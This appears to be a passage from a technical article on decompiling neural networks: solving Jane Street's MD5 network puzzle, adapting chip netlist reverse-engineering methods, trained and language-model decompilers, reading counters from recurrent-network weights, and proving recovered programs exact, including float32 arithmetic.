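None of this contains 32 blocks of computation. MD5 has 64 steps in four rounds of sixteen, and the 32 in its definition is the number of bits in a word. Thirty-two periods of 48 layers would cover only 1,536 of the network's 2,721 layers. If each period covered two steps, 32 periods would cover all 64, but each would have to be about 85 layers long. The clue led Alex to the right family of functions, but it doesn't match MD5.

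Another solver's account fits the layer count better. It describes 64 repeated sections of 84 layers, each processing four characters. If the solver counted linear layers and ReLUs separately, each section has 42 linear layers, and the 64 sections have 2,688. That leaves 33 of the 2,721 for handling the length, adding the starting values and testing the result.

The same solver got further than Alex by tracing the network by hand. They recognised additions and XORs, constants that the network loaded in every cycle, and shift amounts that differed between otherwise identical sections. All of these appear in Rivest's formula. But they thought they were looking at a deliberately weak cipher, and they spent about five days of their week on the puzzle trying to reverse the function, which nobody knows how to do. Eventually they described the structure to ChatGPT, which suggested MD5, and they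 confirmed this by hashing known words.

### The bug in the length

Alex, too, was reluctant to accept that he couldn't run the function backwards. He had found that the network didn't produce the correct MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. A broken hash function might be easier to reverse than a sound one, so he spent two days tracking down the fault.

He asked Google's Gemini to write a program for MD5 and then matched the network's units to the program's variables. His code recorded the sequence of values each variable took and searched the network's repeating blocks for units with the same values. Some ranges of units held exactly the bits of a variable, and others held intermediate results. With this map he could enter a long text and follow the network and the program side by side until they diverged.

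The fault was in the first seven layers, where a circuit computes the text's length in bits and should split it across four bytes, each holding at most 255. For a 48-character text, which is 384 bits long, the bytes should be 128, 1, 0 and 0, since 384 = 128 + 1·256. The circuit never carried into the second byte, so it stored 384, 0, 0 and 0.

The network then converts the first of these numbers into eight bits. For 384, Alex found that it produced the values 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, starting with the lowest bit. A converter that starts at the top and subtracts 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 2, each at most once, would give this result. It removes 254 in total and leaves the remaining 130 in the position for the lowest bit. The same rule gives the values for other lengths:

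| Characters | Bits | Correct length bytes | Bytes in the network | First byte as "bits", lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 104 | 104, 0, 0, 0 | 104, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 31 | 248 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 32 | 256 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 256, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 48 | 384 | 128, 1, 0, 0 | 384, 0, 0, 0 | 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 55 | 440 | 184, 1, 0, 0 | 440, 0, 0, 0 | 186, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

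Jane Street says in one place that the bug affects inputs longer than 32 characters, and in another that it affects lengths of 256 bits or more. A 32-character input is exactly 256 bits long, so the encoding goes wrong from 32 characters under the second description but only from 33 under the first.

Multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the eight values still add up to the correct total, 384, but the gates that take them as inputs work correctly only for zeros and ones. For example, an AND gate of the form ReLU(a + b − 1) returns 129 for inputs of 130 and 0, where it should return 0. The error comes from the out-of-range input, since the whole-number arithmetic remains exact throughout.

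The damaged length word enters the hash only once in each round, at steps 15, 26, 36 and 51, so the first fourteen steps are correct for every input. Inputs have at most 55 characters, so only the 24 lengths from 32 to 55 are affected. Alex could try every length to see what the network did, and from this he could describe a modified MD5 that also matches the network on long inputs.

The modified function looked as hard to reverse as the original. This is expected, because an attacker gains only a choice among 24 faulty lengths, and the other 60 steps work as Rivest intended. Disappointed again, Alex wrote to the address on the puzzle page and described what he had found. He was surprised to learn from the reply that the designers hadn't known about the bug. They suggested that he try the puzzle one last time.

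### Two English words

The designers had made the answer easy to guess for anyone who knew the hash. It was two lower-case English words separated by a space, and they had left small hints about this. In the puzzle page's code, Jane Street had put the comment "two words?" next to "vegetable dog", which has the same form.

Alex had already tried guessing pairs of words from a list of the 10,000 most common ones, but none of the 100 million pairs was right. He found the answer with a larger list. Jane Street doesn't print it, but the solution by Nunes confirms that it is "bitter lesson". *The Bitter Lesson* is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods that exploit computing power keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. The phrase has 13 characters, so the bug doesn't affect it.

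Identifying the function helped Alex interpret the failed search. When a word list produces no match, the list may be too short, the answer may not be a pair of words, or the analyst may be computing the wrong hash. Alex had ruled out the last possibility by checking MD5 against the network's own values, and so could get a longer list. Identifying the function also makes each guess faster to test. The solver who counted 64 sections estimated that the hash function was roughly a thousand times faster to compute than the network.

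### Reading the target and skipping the middle

Nunes took a much shorter route. PyTorch's usual loading function can execute code hidden in a model file, so Nunes read the stored numbers directly, paired each list of weights with the list of biases after it, and divided the number of weights by the number of biases to work out each layer's shape. Nunes then got the sixteen target bytes from the last two layers. The program hashed phrases from Sutton's essay, and the first one it tried was the answer. The run took about 1.2 seconds, and Nunes concludes that the other 2,719 layers were never needed.

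Sixteen bytes suggest MD5, and anyone can test that guess by hashing a word list and looking for a match. This works for finding the answer, but the speed is less impressive than it sounds, because nothing in the last two layers points to Sutton's essay. Alex tried 100 million combinations without success, and even the fallback, with about 80 words and 6,400 combinations, could only work for someone who already had a good idea of the answer.

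The write-up also says that the network implements MD5, but its evidence for this is thin. Nunes ran the full network on five texts. "Bitter lesson" gave 1, which means that all sixteen bytes agreed with MD5 for that text. The other four gave −15, which shows only that none of their bytes matched the target, and almost any function would give that result. A network that compared its input with thirteen stored characters, and output the target bytes if they all matched, would have passed the same tests without containing any hash function. The tests also couldn't reveal the bug, because the longest text has 17 characters.

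Set side by side, the two solutions reach very different results on everything except the answer itself:

| | Alex | Nunes |
|---|---|---|
| Function | MD5 for short inputs, a modified MD5 for long ones | MD5, with one positive match |
| Location of the steps | units matched to MD5's variables | last two layers only |
| Accepted input | "bitter lesson" | "bitter lesson" |
| Prediction for 48 characters | the faulty hash | the correct hash, which is wrong |
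| Proof for all inputs | none | none |

Alex learned most of what he knew about how the network works during the two days he spent on the bug, but the work didn't bring him any closer to the password.

Nunes's write-up needs a few corrections. It dates the puzzle to February 2026, a year too late. It describes the three groups of biases as redundant copies, kept for robustness, when in fact they are the three terms of the equality test, and the test fails if any of them is missing. It also prints two different hashes. The section on extracting the target gives

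c7ef65233c40aa32c2b9ace37595fa7c,

but the final table has 7495 in place of 7595 near the end, both for the target and for the hash of the answer. The first version is right. It agrees with the list of bytes, where the thirteenth is 117, or 75 in hexadecimal, and Rivest's algorithm gives the same value for "bitter lesson".

Finally, the write-up's claim that "bitter lesson" is the only input the network accepts is almost certainly false. There are about 2¹⁴⁷ strings of 31 lower-case letters and spaces, all short enough to escape the bug, but only 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. If MD5 spreads its outputs evenly, roughly 700,000 of those strings have the target hash and would make the network output 1, though nobody knows a practical way to find one.

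## Reading a program back out of the weights

Alex found MD5 by guessing that the puzzle contained a well-known hash function and comparing the network's values with several candidates. That would have failed if the designer had invented the function. Alex would then have had to decompile the network, which means translating its weights into a readable program that computes the same function. Analysts have done this in several ways, each of which depends on knowing something about the network in advance.

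### Matching blocks against known functions

Chip analysts have worked on a very similar problem for two decades. A chip designer writes code with named parts, such as counters and adders. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout of shapes for the factory. An analyst can recover the netlist from the layout. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced an open-source framework for analysing netlists, lists three things that the recovered netlist lacks: meaningful labels, module boundaries, and the hierarchy that shows which modules belong to which. A ReLU network made of gates also lacks these three things.

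*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on reverse-engineering hardware, divides the work into four steps: partitioning the gates into groups, identifying what each group is, recovering the algorithm, and making sense of the whole. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze et al., 2013) presents a set of algorithms that start from an unstructured netlist and are meant to help chip buyers detect malicious circuits and stolen designs.

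To identify a group of gates with, say, three input bits, the analyst computes its outputs for all eight possible inputs and looks them up in a library of known functions. For inputs 000 to 111 in order, the outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 are those of a three-bit XOR, and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 are those of "at least two of three". Two groups that take the same three bits and have these two output tables compute the sum and the carry for one column of an addition. If each column's carry feeds the next column, the whole chain is an adder, and the direction of the carries shows which bit is the lowest.

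This also works for ReLU networks, because the truth table doesn't depend on how the designer built the gate. An XOR gate has the same four outputs whether it's built in one layer or three.

The analyst also has to find the right order of the inputs, as *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out. For example, the first two rounds of MD5, sixteen steps each, both use a multiplexer, a block in which one bit selects which of two others to pass on. In the first round, register b selects between c and d, and in the second, d selects between b and c. An analyst who ignored the order couldn't tell the two rounds apart. Three inputs can be ordered in only 6 ways, but eight can be ordered in 40,320, and the 64 input bits of a 32-bit adder in about 10⁸⁹. Matching small blocks and assembling them is therefore much easier than matching a whole adder at once.

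Constants need no such search, because anyone who reads one of MD5's constants off a network can find it in Rivest's specification.

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes the procedure on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. The team first cleaned up the netlist with steps much like the exact reductions described earlier, such as removing 594 buffers, which only pass a signal on, and 353 duplicate gates. They then found the arithmetic by scanning for connected carry gates. But more than 5,000 gates formed one group in which every gate could influence every other, and the team had to pick out the 615 gates of the chip's five interfaces by hand.

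A library helps only if its blocks are still in the network. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) notes that a word-level block may have been optimised together with its surroundings. The network that tests whether two numbers add up to 5 is an extreme case, because its reduced version no longer contains an adder. An analyst who plans to match blocks should therefore keep the unsimplified network. A search for carry chains would also miss the parallel adder in the Jane Street network, which computes all its carries together rather than in a chain.

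Position can also help identify which bits belong together. *LADA* (2026) recovers registers, the groups of bits that a chip stores together, from the physical layout as well as the data flow. A network's units also have an order, and Alex found the bits of some MD5 variables in consecutive units.

### A chip that checks a puzzle

In August 2026 Jane Street followed its neural network puzzle with a second one, which gave solvers the complete layout of a chip and some sample inputs and outputs. Solvers had to recover the netlist, work out what the chip was for, and use it to obtain the answer, which was a text. Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* (October 2026) reports about 400 submissions.

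The layout had no signal names, but the designers had left in the names of the cells, the ready-made components that make up the chip. Van Driel and Post explain in *Reverse engineering an ASIC* that a solver could use these names to recognise a standard library with public documentation and look up what each cell does. So the solvers started with gates whose functions they knew, whereas someone analysing a neural network starts with only the weights.

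outercloud.dev's *Reverse Engineering an ASIC* (2026) describes a typical next step. A script turned the netlist into a graph, deleted all gates that had no connection to the output signalling success, and deleted the buffers that distribute the clock signal. It then searched for a pattern. A flip-flop is a component that stores one bit until the next tick of the clock, and a flip-flop joined to a multiplexer can either keep its bit or take a new one, so the script marked each such pair as a register. Most of the flip-flops didn't fit the pattern and seemed only to hold a value temporarily.

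The chip turned out to check solutions to Star Battle, a puzzle in which the player places two stars in each row, column and coloured region of an 11 × 11 grid, with no two stars touching. It reads one square per clock tick for 121 ticks. Each row, column and region has its own two-bit counter, 33 in all, so anyone who had understood one counter could recognise the others. Recent squares are stored in a delay line, a row of flip-flops that pass a bit along. If the squares arrive row by row, the neighbours of the current square arrived 1, 10, 11 and 12 ticks earlier, so when the current square holds a star, the chip only has to check that none of those did.

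Unlike MD5, these checks are not one-way, so a constraint solver can find a valid grid once it has the rules. Most entrants had such a solver, z3, among their tools.

One entrant, Alejandro Soto Franco, built a model of the chip that matched every sample input and output but was still wrong. Some cells that should always supply a 1 supplied a 0 in his model. This disabled the check for touching stars, so the model accepted invalid grids. He found the error by comparing the model with a separate simulation on additional inputs. The samples had never exercised the broken part, which can happen just as easily with a program recovered from weights.

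### A decompiler trained on Tracr's output

Someone has to build a library of blocks. In 2024, Thurnherr and Riesen instead tried training a neural network to learn the correspondence between weights and code. Tracr can compile any number of programs, so they could generate as many pairs of programs and weights as they needed.

Thurnherr and Riesen generated random programs in RASP, Tracr's source language. The generator starts with a pool of two variables, the input characters and their positions. It repeatedly picks an operation, applies it to randomly chosen variables from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. After a while, it starts removing variables once it has used them, and the last one left becomes the program's output. They discarded programs that Tracr compiled incorrectly or too slowly, which left about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each with its compiled network.

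Their decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's system for turning speech into text. Instead of audio, it takes a network's weight matrices, along with each matrix's shape, position and role. It then writes the program using four tokens per line, one for the operation and the rest for up to three inputs.

They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each piece of the program from the correct preceding pieces. In the other, it predicted each piece from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

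| Share of the 1,000 programs | Given the correct beginning | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports exact reproduction for more than 30 per cent and equivalence for more than 70 per cent, but these figures come from different tests. An analyst doesn't have the correct beginning of the program, so the relevant figures are 26 per cent for exact reproduction and 73 per cent for equivalence. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decompiler does better with its own output because it can stay consistent with its earlier choices, even where they differ from the original program.

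A decompiled program can differ from the original and still be correct. In one example, the only difference is that one program takes the absolute value of x where the other returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These functions differ only for negative x, and here x is a count, so it is never negative.

More serious errors are programs that compile but compute the wrong function. These made up 18 per cent of the outputs, since 91 per cent compiled and only 73 per cent had the right function. An analyst who has Tracr can catch many of these errors by recompiling the recovered program and comparing the new weights with the originals. An exact match confirms that the program is right, but a mismatch is inconclusive because equivalent programs can compile to different weights.

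The test may also have been easier than it looks. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program in the sample. The test programs came from the same generator, so many of them probably computed functions that were already in the decompiler's training data.

The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, which Thurnherr and Riesen regard as an obstacle to using it on large models. They also found that a person can need several minutes to understand even a 5-to-12-line RASP program. Because the decompiler was trained only on weights produced by Tracr, there is no reason to expect it to work on the output of another compiler.

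### Language models as decompilers

Weight-space programming covers reading weights as well as writing them. In the best-known experiment by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote a network to play Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517 points, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with a standard algorithm. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, since other researchers have reached 679 with a well-tuned version of the same algorithm, though under conditions that may differ. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, judged the post's eight experiments to be of very unequal strength, with some resting on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

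Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, to test whether it was recalling a network it had seen. A network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0 on these versions, but Astra's new networks averaged 515 on both. This suggested that Astra works out a strategy from the game's code and then translates it into weights. If so, it should be possible to translate the weights back into the strategy.

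Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, worked on this task separately. Each received the network's weights and architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. The 600 inputs record which of six kinds of object are in each cell of a 10 × 10 grid, and the six outputs stand for the possible actions. The models were allowed to analyse the weights with Python programs, but not to run the network or any of its layers on any input, simulate the game, search the web, or look at other files.

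Opus finished in about six minutes and wrote 37,000 tokens (word fragments). Astra took about four minutes and wrote 9,000. Goworek and colleagues found that both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested. Over 1,000 games, the two programs and the network each had an average score of 502.9.

The two models also agreed that two units track the ball's direction, four calculate where it will come down after bouncing off the sides, and the second layer steers the paddle there. A ReLU is well suited to computing a bounce. For example, if the last column is 9 and the ball would reach column z without a wall, its mirrored position is z − 2·ReLU(z − 9), so 11 becomes 7. (This example is simplified, and the network may handle bounces differently.) Neither model found any connection from the bricks to the chosen move. Their account matches the design notes Astra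 supplied when it wrote the network.

Goworek and colleagues also had both models decompile three weaker networks, which earlier or less capable models had written. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1. The decompiled programs matched them in every tested state too, including their mistakes. Both models had the game's source code, but a sensible Breakout program written from the rules would have played differently from a network that scores 1 point in most games. The decompiled programs must therefore have come from the weights.

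In another test, the models were told nothing about the game. Both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and both produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation. Opus also named the ball, its trail and the paddle. Without the information about the game, the models needed more than twice as many tokens as before, about 46,000 for Opus and 21,000 for Astra.

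A decompiled program can match its network on more boards when the network's deciding units always switch fully on or off. In Astra's network they do, because their weights are 200 to 1,000, and the decompiled programs match the network even on boards that can never occur. The deciding units in Opus's own Breakout network have weights of about 3. On impossible boards they can land between on and off, and simple rules describe the network exactly only on boards from real games.

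Decompiling a network seems to be no harder than writing one. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own Breakout network scored 14, decompiled Astra's network into a program that matched it in every tested state.

The restrictions were only instructions, and nothing prevented the models from running the network. Another AI agent checked afterwards and found that they had complied. The study took three days, and the two model families it evaluated wrote most of its code. The agreement in 49,189 states is easy to reproduce, though, and doesn't depend on how the models arrived at their programs.

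### Reading counters from the weights

A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, using its values after each step as the input to the next. If the units can hold only a limited set of whole numbers, the network has a finite number of states, and each state determines the next. Such a network is a state machine, and an analyst can sometimes read its rules directly from the weights.

One task in WEBench, the benchmark by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, uses recurrent networks that have 23 ReLU units and take no input. Each network contains several counters and has four outputs. The solver has to state exactly how many steps each output takes to repeat. It may run the network up to 50 times, for 1,024 steps each, but the answer can exceed ten trillion steps.

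Two units are enough for a counter. At every step, both take new values computed from the old ones:

- r becomes ReLU(r + 1 − P·p)
- p becomes ReLU(r + 3 − P − P·p)

The unit r counts up by 1. When it reaches P − 1, p becomes 1, and in the next step the term −P·p sets r back to 0. For P = 3, starting from r = 1 and p = 0, the values are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
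| r | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So p pulses every three steps. An analyst who recognises this pair of units can read the period from the weight −3 without running the network.

Other units combine the counters. Suppose one counter pulses at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, another pulses at steps 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on, and an AND gate fires when both pulse together. The gate then fires at steps that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 3 when divided by 6. By the Chinese remainder theorem, such steps exist exactly when the greatest common divisor of the two periods divides the difference between the remainders. The greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2, and the difference is also 2, so the pulses coincide. They coincide every 12 steps, the least common multiple of the periods, at 9, 21, 33 and so on. If a third counter advances at each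 coincidence and passes on every fifth pulse, its output repeats every 5 · 12 = 60 steps.

If the second counter pulsed at steps 2, 8, 14 and so on instead, the difference between the remainders would be 1, which isn't divisible by 2, so the gate would never switch on. This argument covers every future step, whereas running the network could only show that the gate hadn't switched on so far.

The periods in the benchmark grow very large in the same way. In one network, counters with periods of 152 and 428 coincide every 16,264 steps. (The paper's description of the case calls this number the greatest common divisor, but it is the least common multiple.) The coincidences drive a chain of four counters that divide by 488, 234, 66 and 220, so the last output repeats after

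16,264 · 488 · 234 · 66 · 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

Simulating one cycle at a million steps per second would take about ten months. Astra passed all 20 instances of the task without ever running the network. It used the same arithmetic in three related families of tasks, which involved building such networks, shrinking them or making them run faster. It passed all 95 scored instances across the four families.

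### Shuffled and rescaled units

Counters are harder to spot when a designer disguises them. For another WEBench task, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's generator builds a network with counters and a small state machine, then shuffles and rescales the network's units.

Shuffling changes the order in which the file lists the units. Each unit keeps its bias and all its connections, so every weighted sum contains the same terms. Rescaling, as in the XOR example, multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ, so the two changes cancel. The network's outputs stay the same in both cases, provided the starting values are reordered and rescaled too.

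Take the counter with P = 3, and scale r by 4 and p by ½. Writing R and Q for the new values, the rules become:

- R becomes ReLU(R + 4 − 24Q)
- Q becomes ReLU(R/8 − 3Q)

From the same starting point, R runs through 4, 8, 0, 4, 8, 0 and Q through 0, ½, 0, 0, ½, 0. Together they still form a counter of period 3, but this is hard to see from the weights −24 and 1/8. After shuffling, the two units could also be anywhere in the list, so the analyst no longer knows which units belong together.

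Rescaling a unit leaves some numbers unchanged. A unit's weight on itself is both incoming and outgoing, so λ cancels and Q keeps the weight −3. The product of the weights around any loop also stays the same. From R to Q and back, it is 1/8 · (−24) = −3, as before. In the cycle-length task, where all the numbers were whole numbers times powers of two, Astra began by rescaling the units until every weight was a whole number. This made the pairs of units that formed counters recognisable.

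This method needs exact states. If a network stores its count in units with smoothly curved activation functions, such as the tanh units in many recurrent networks, the count drifts slightly at every step, and the weights contain no exact whole-number rule for the method to recover.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Analysts don't always notice when a method has failed. A block that matches nothing in the library stays unnamed, which leaves a visible gap. If no rescaling turns the weights into whole numbers, the analyst knows that counter arithmetic doesn't apply without changes. But a trained decompiler or a language model usually produces a program whether or not it is correct. Of the programs from Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler that compiled, about one in five computed the wrong function, and nothing in the code showed the error.

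Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that labelled inputs can make even a trained game network easy to recognise, because the first layer shows where each kind of object matters. The language models could interpret the written Breakout network without labels, but they had to reconstruct the grid first. Without it, they might still have produced a program that matched the network in every state, but its conditions would have referred to 600 unnamed values, with nothing to identify the ball.

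## Proving that the recovered program matches the network

The Breakout programs that two language models decompiled from the network chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that researchers tested. This is strong evidence that they match, but the programs could still disagree with the network in an untested state.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often random tests miss an error. They made 200 single-weight changes to each of four model-written networks, setting the weight to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or flipping its sign. Using an exact method, they found that 567 of the 800 changes made the network wrong on at least one input. They then tested each of these 567 faulty networks on 20,000 random inputs, and 42 of the networks, or 7.4 per cent, still answered every input correctly.

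| Network | Changes that broke it | Missed by 20,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Packet routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card-number checksum | 51 | 12 |

The routing network chooses an exit for a 32-bit internet address by comparing the address's first bits with a list of routes. A route that specifies 20 bits applies to one address in 1,048,576, so a test of 20,000 random addresses has about a 2 per cent chance of including an address that uses it. If a changed weight affects only that route, the test will probably miss the change.

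Running more tests of the same kind doesn't always expose an error. The shortest-path network, which is right only for distances up to 4,096, passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. The links in these graphs have lengths from 1 to 5, so no shortest path can be longer than 199 · 5 = 995, and the network would pass any number of further tests of that size.

### What a certificate has to state

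To certify a recovered program, an analyst must prove that it gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from specifications instead, had a language model write a network from each one, and proved that each network matched its specification. The same proofs would work for a recovered program, but the analyst would first have to find the structure that makes them short.

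Some domains need careful description. For the network that decides whether a chess king is in check, the domain is all boards with at most one piece per square, exactly one white king, and the two kings not on adjacent squares. Outside this domain, the network may wrongly classify the king as in check.

A certificate also has to say which arithmetic it covers. Most proofs treat a network's values as exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds them.

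### When float32 arithmetic is exact

Adding float32 numbers in a different order can change their sum. For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because float32 rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds a unit's terms depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs it processes at once, so the same weights can give different outputs on different machines.

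Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a theorem that excludes this for many hard-coded networks. It counts every value in steps of a grid. If all the weights, biases and inputs are whole numbers, one step is 1. If some weights are quarters, one step is ¼. For each unit, the analyst adds up the sizes of all its terms, ignoring their signs:

M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b|.

If M is at most 2²⁴ steps for every unit and every allowed input, float32 gives the exact result in any order of addition. The proof is short. Each term is a whole number of steps, so every partial sum is too, and no partial sum can be larger than M. Float32 can hold all of these numbers, so it never rounds. A ReLU doesn't round either, so the next layer receives exact values and the argument repeats. (The theorem also assumes standard rounding and excludes extremely coarse or fine grids.)

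In the network that tests whether two numbers add up to 5, the largest M belongs to unit e₁ = ReLU(4s₂ + 2s₁ + w − 6). When the sum is 6, the unit's terms have sizes 4, 2, 0 and 6, so M is 4 + 2 + 0 + 6 = 12. Among the study's networks with a fixed set of inputs, the largest M was about 2.1 million, an eighth of the limit. Because M ignores signs, the terms 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ have an M of 2²⁵ + 1 even though they add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

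The theorem no longer holds if any part of the calculation uses a shorter format. Float16 has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can hold only even numbers. The shortest-path network starts from 4,096 and subtracts the length of each link. After a link of length 5 it should hold 4,091, which float16 can't represent, so the first distance is wrong. Errors begin later in a network that measures distances in mazes. Along a corridor, one of its running totals grows by 3 per step, and the errors begin at step 684 in float16 and at step 88 in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant binary digits. TF32, a shortened format that some graphics chips use to multiply matrices, also invalidates the theorem, as do fast convolution methods that compute different intermediate values.

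Some weights, such as 0.01, have no short binary form. For networks that contain them, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how large the rounding error can get and compare it with the error that would change the answer. Their Roman numeral reader is off by at most 0.0088 before it rounds to a whole number, and it would take an error of 0.5 to change the answer.

### Five ways to cover every input

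The simplest proof is to test every input. The 8-bit arithmetic unit performs five operations on pairs of numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 5 · 256 · 256 = 327,680 inputs. Because the float32 theorem applies, running the network once on each input proves that it is exact on any machine that meets the theorem's conditions. Fewer tests are needed when some input bits cannot affect the output. The routing network accepts 2³² addresses, but its weights make the output depend on only 20 of the 32 bits, so testing about a million patterns covers every address.

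The Luhn checksum, which protects card numbers against typing errors, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. A number is valid if the total is divisible by 10. Trying all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits would take more than 4,000 years at the speed of the arithmetic unit's enumeration, so the checksum network needs a different method, dynamic programming, which groups inputs that have the same effect on the network.

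A three-digit version, where only the middle digit is doubled, shows how to avoid checking every number. Suppose every hidden unit depends only on the total. After the first digit, the total is between 0 and 9. The second digit adds 0 to 9, which gives 100 combinations but only 19 totals, from 0 to 18. After the third digit there are 28 totals, from 0 to 27. All numbers with the same total produce the same output, so 28 checks cover all 1,000 numbers. The network must accept the totals 0, 10 and 20 and reject the rest.

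The network's total might be wrong, so the checker stores it together with the remainder that the true rule gives. Suppose the network counted a middle 8 as 6 instead of the correct 7 (8 doubled is 16, and 16 − 9 = 7). For the number 182, its total would be 1 + 6 + 2 = 9, while the correct total is 10. The checker would then reach the state "network's total 9, true remainder 0", in which the network rejects a valid number.

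For 16 digits, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 145 states, as expected, because sixteen values from 0 to 9 have a sum between 0 and 144. The network gives the right answer in every state.

The SMT solver z3 proved the chess network correct, one king's square at a time. Tests on 100,132 positions from random games had also found no error, but the king was in check in only 2.76 per cent of those positions.

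The gene finder is a recurrent network that reads DNA three letters at a time. It outputs the amino acid for each triplet inside a gene and "not in a gene" elsewhere. DNA strings can have any length, so the checker can't test every input. It instead starts from the network's initial state, applies each of the 64 possible triplets, and adds any new state to a list. It repeats this for every state on the list until no new states appear. The network can reach only three states, so it has 3 · 64 = 192 possible transitions. All of them are correct, so the network is correct on strings of any length.

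Finally, the shortest-path network calls for a proof by induction. Each node holds a number that is larger the closer the node is to the source. The source starts at 4,096 and all the others at 0. In every round, a node compares its own value c with m, the largest value it can get by taking a neighbour's value and subtracting the length of the link between them. It keeps the larger of the two, which the network computes as

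ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c).

A node joined to the source by a link of length 5 gets the value 4,091 in the first round, and the network outputs the node's distance as 4,096 − 4,091 = 5.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this formula for all 16.8 million possible pairs of c and m. The rest follows by induction. If the values are right for all paths of at most t links, one more round makes them right for all paths of at most t + 1 links. The argument doesn't depend on the graph's size, so the proof covers every graph with n nodes, provided the network runs for at least n − 1 rounds. The proof also explains the limit. A node's value can't fall below 0, so the network's answer can't exceed 4,096.

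| Network | Method | Certified domain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | enumeration | 327,680 inputs | 4.5 s |
| Card-number checksum | dynamic programming | 10¹⁶ strings | 0.1 s |
| Chess check | SMT | boards as described above | 63 s |
| Gene finder | search of reachable states | DNA of any length | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | induction | graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | 2 s |

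The time a proof takes depends on how many different states the network can reach and has little to do with the number of inputs. Networks with small whole-number weights and few active units can reach very few states.

### Fifteen networks and thirty new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks as exact, including the day-of-the-week network, which passed only after they corrected its one wrong constant. They proved that a thirteenth network, which computes US income tax for 2024, stays within $1.90 of the true amount for incomes up to $2 million. The last two decode noisy messages and detect motion. Those tasks have no exact answer, so the researchers could only compare the networks with the best statistical rule.

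These 15 networks came from an earlier notebook, with one attempt per task, so they don't show how reliably a model writes exact networks. To measure that, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random tables that no model could have memorised. They gave each specification to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, which could use Python to build the weights but not to run or test the network. They counted only the first submission.

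All ten check-digit schemes, all ten routing tables and all five calendars were certified exact, but none of the five tax schedules were. In one float32 run over every whole dollar up to $2 million, the tax schedules' largest errors were between 7 and 11 cents, within the $1 tolerance set in advance. But the study could prove for only one of the five that the error stays below $1 regardless of the order of addition.

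Claude passed all 30, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 23 under the same rules. Qwen passed 25 when it had more time to think and could run its scripts and correct errors. Most of its failures involved calendars. The specifications were new but of familiar types, so the results are weaker evidence about unusual algorithms.

Language models can also produce certificates. One kind of problem in WEBench, the benchmark by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, gives the solver two ReLU networks with 16 inputs between −1 and 1. The solver must supply either an input on which the networks differ or a proof of agreement that the grader can check. GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 scored verification problems in which the weights alone determine the answer.

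### How a valid proof can mislead

A certificate shows that a network matches its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network that implements an outdated tax schedule can be certified just as easily as a correct one. In their study, the same family of models wrote the networks and the reference solutions, so both could in principle reflect the same misreading of a specification. This is unlikely because the specifications consisted mostly of explicit formulas and tables.

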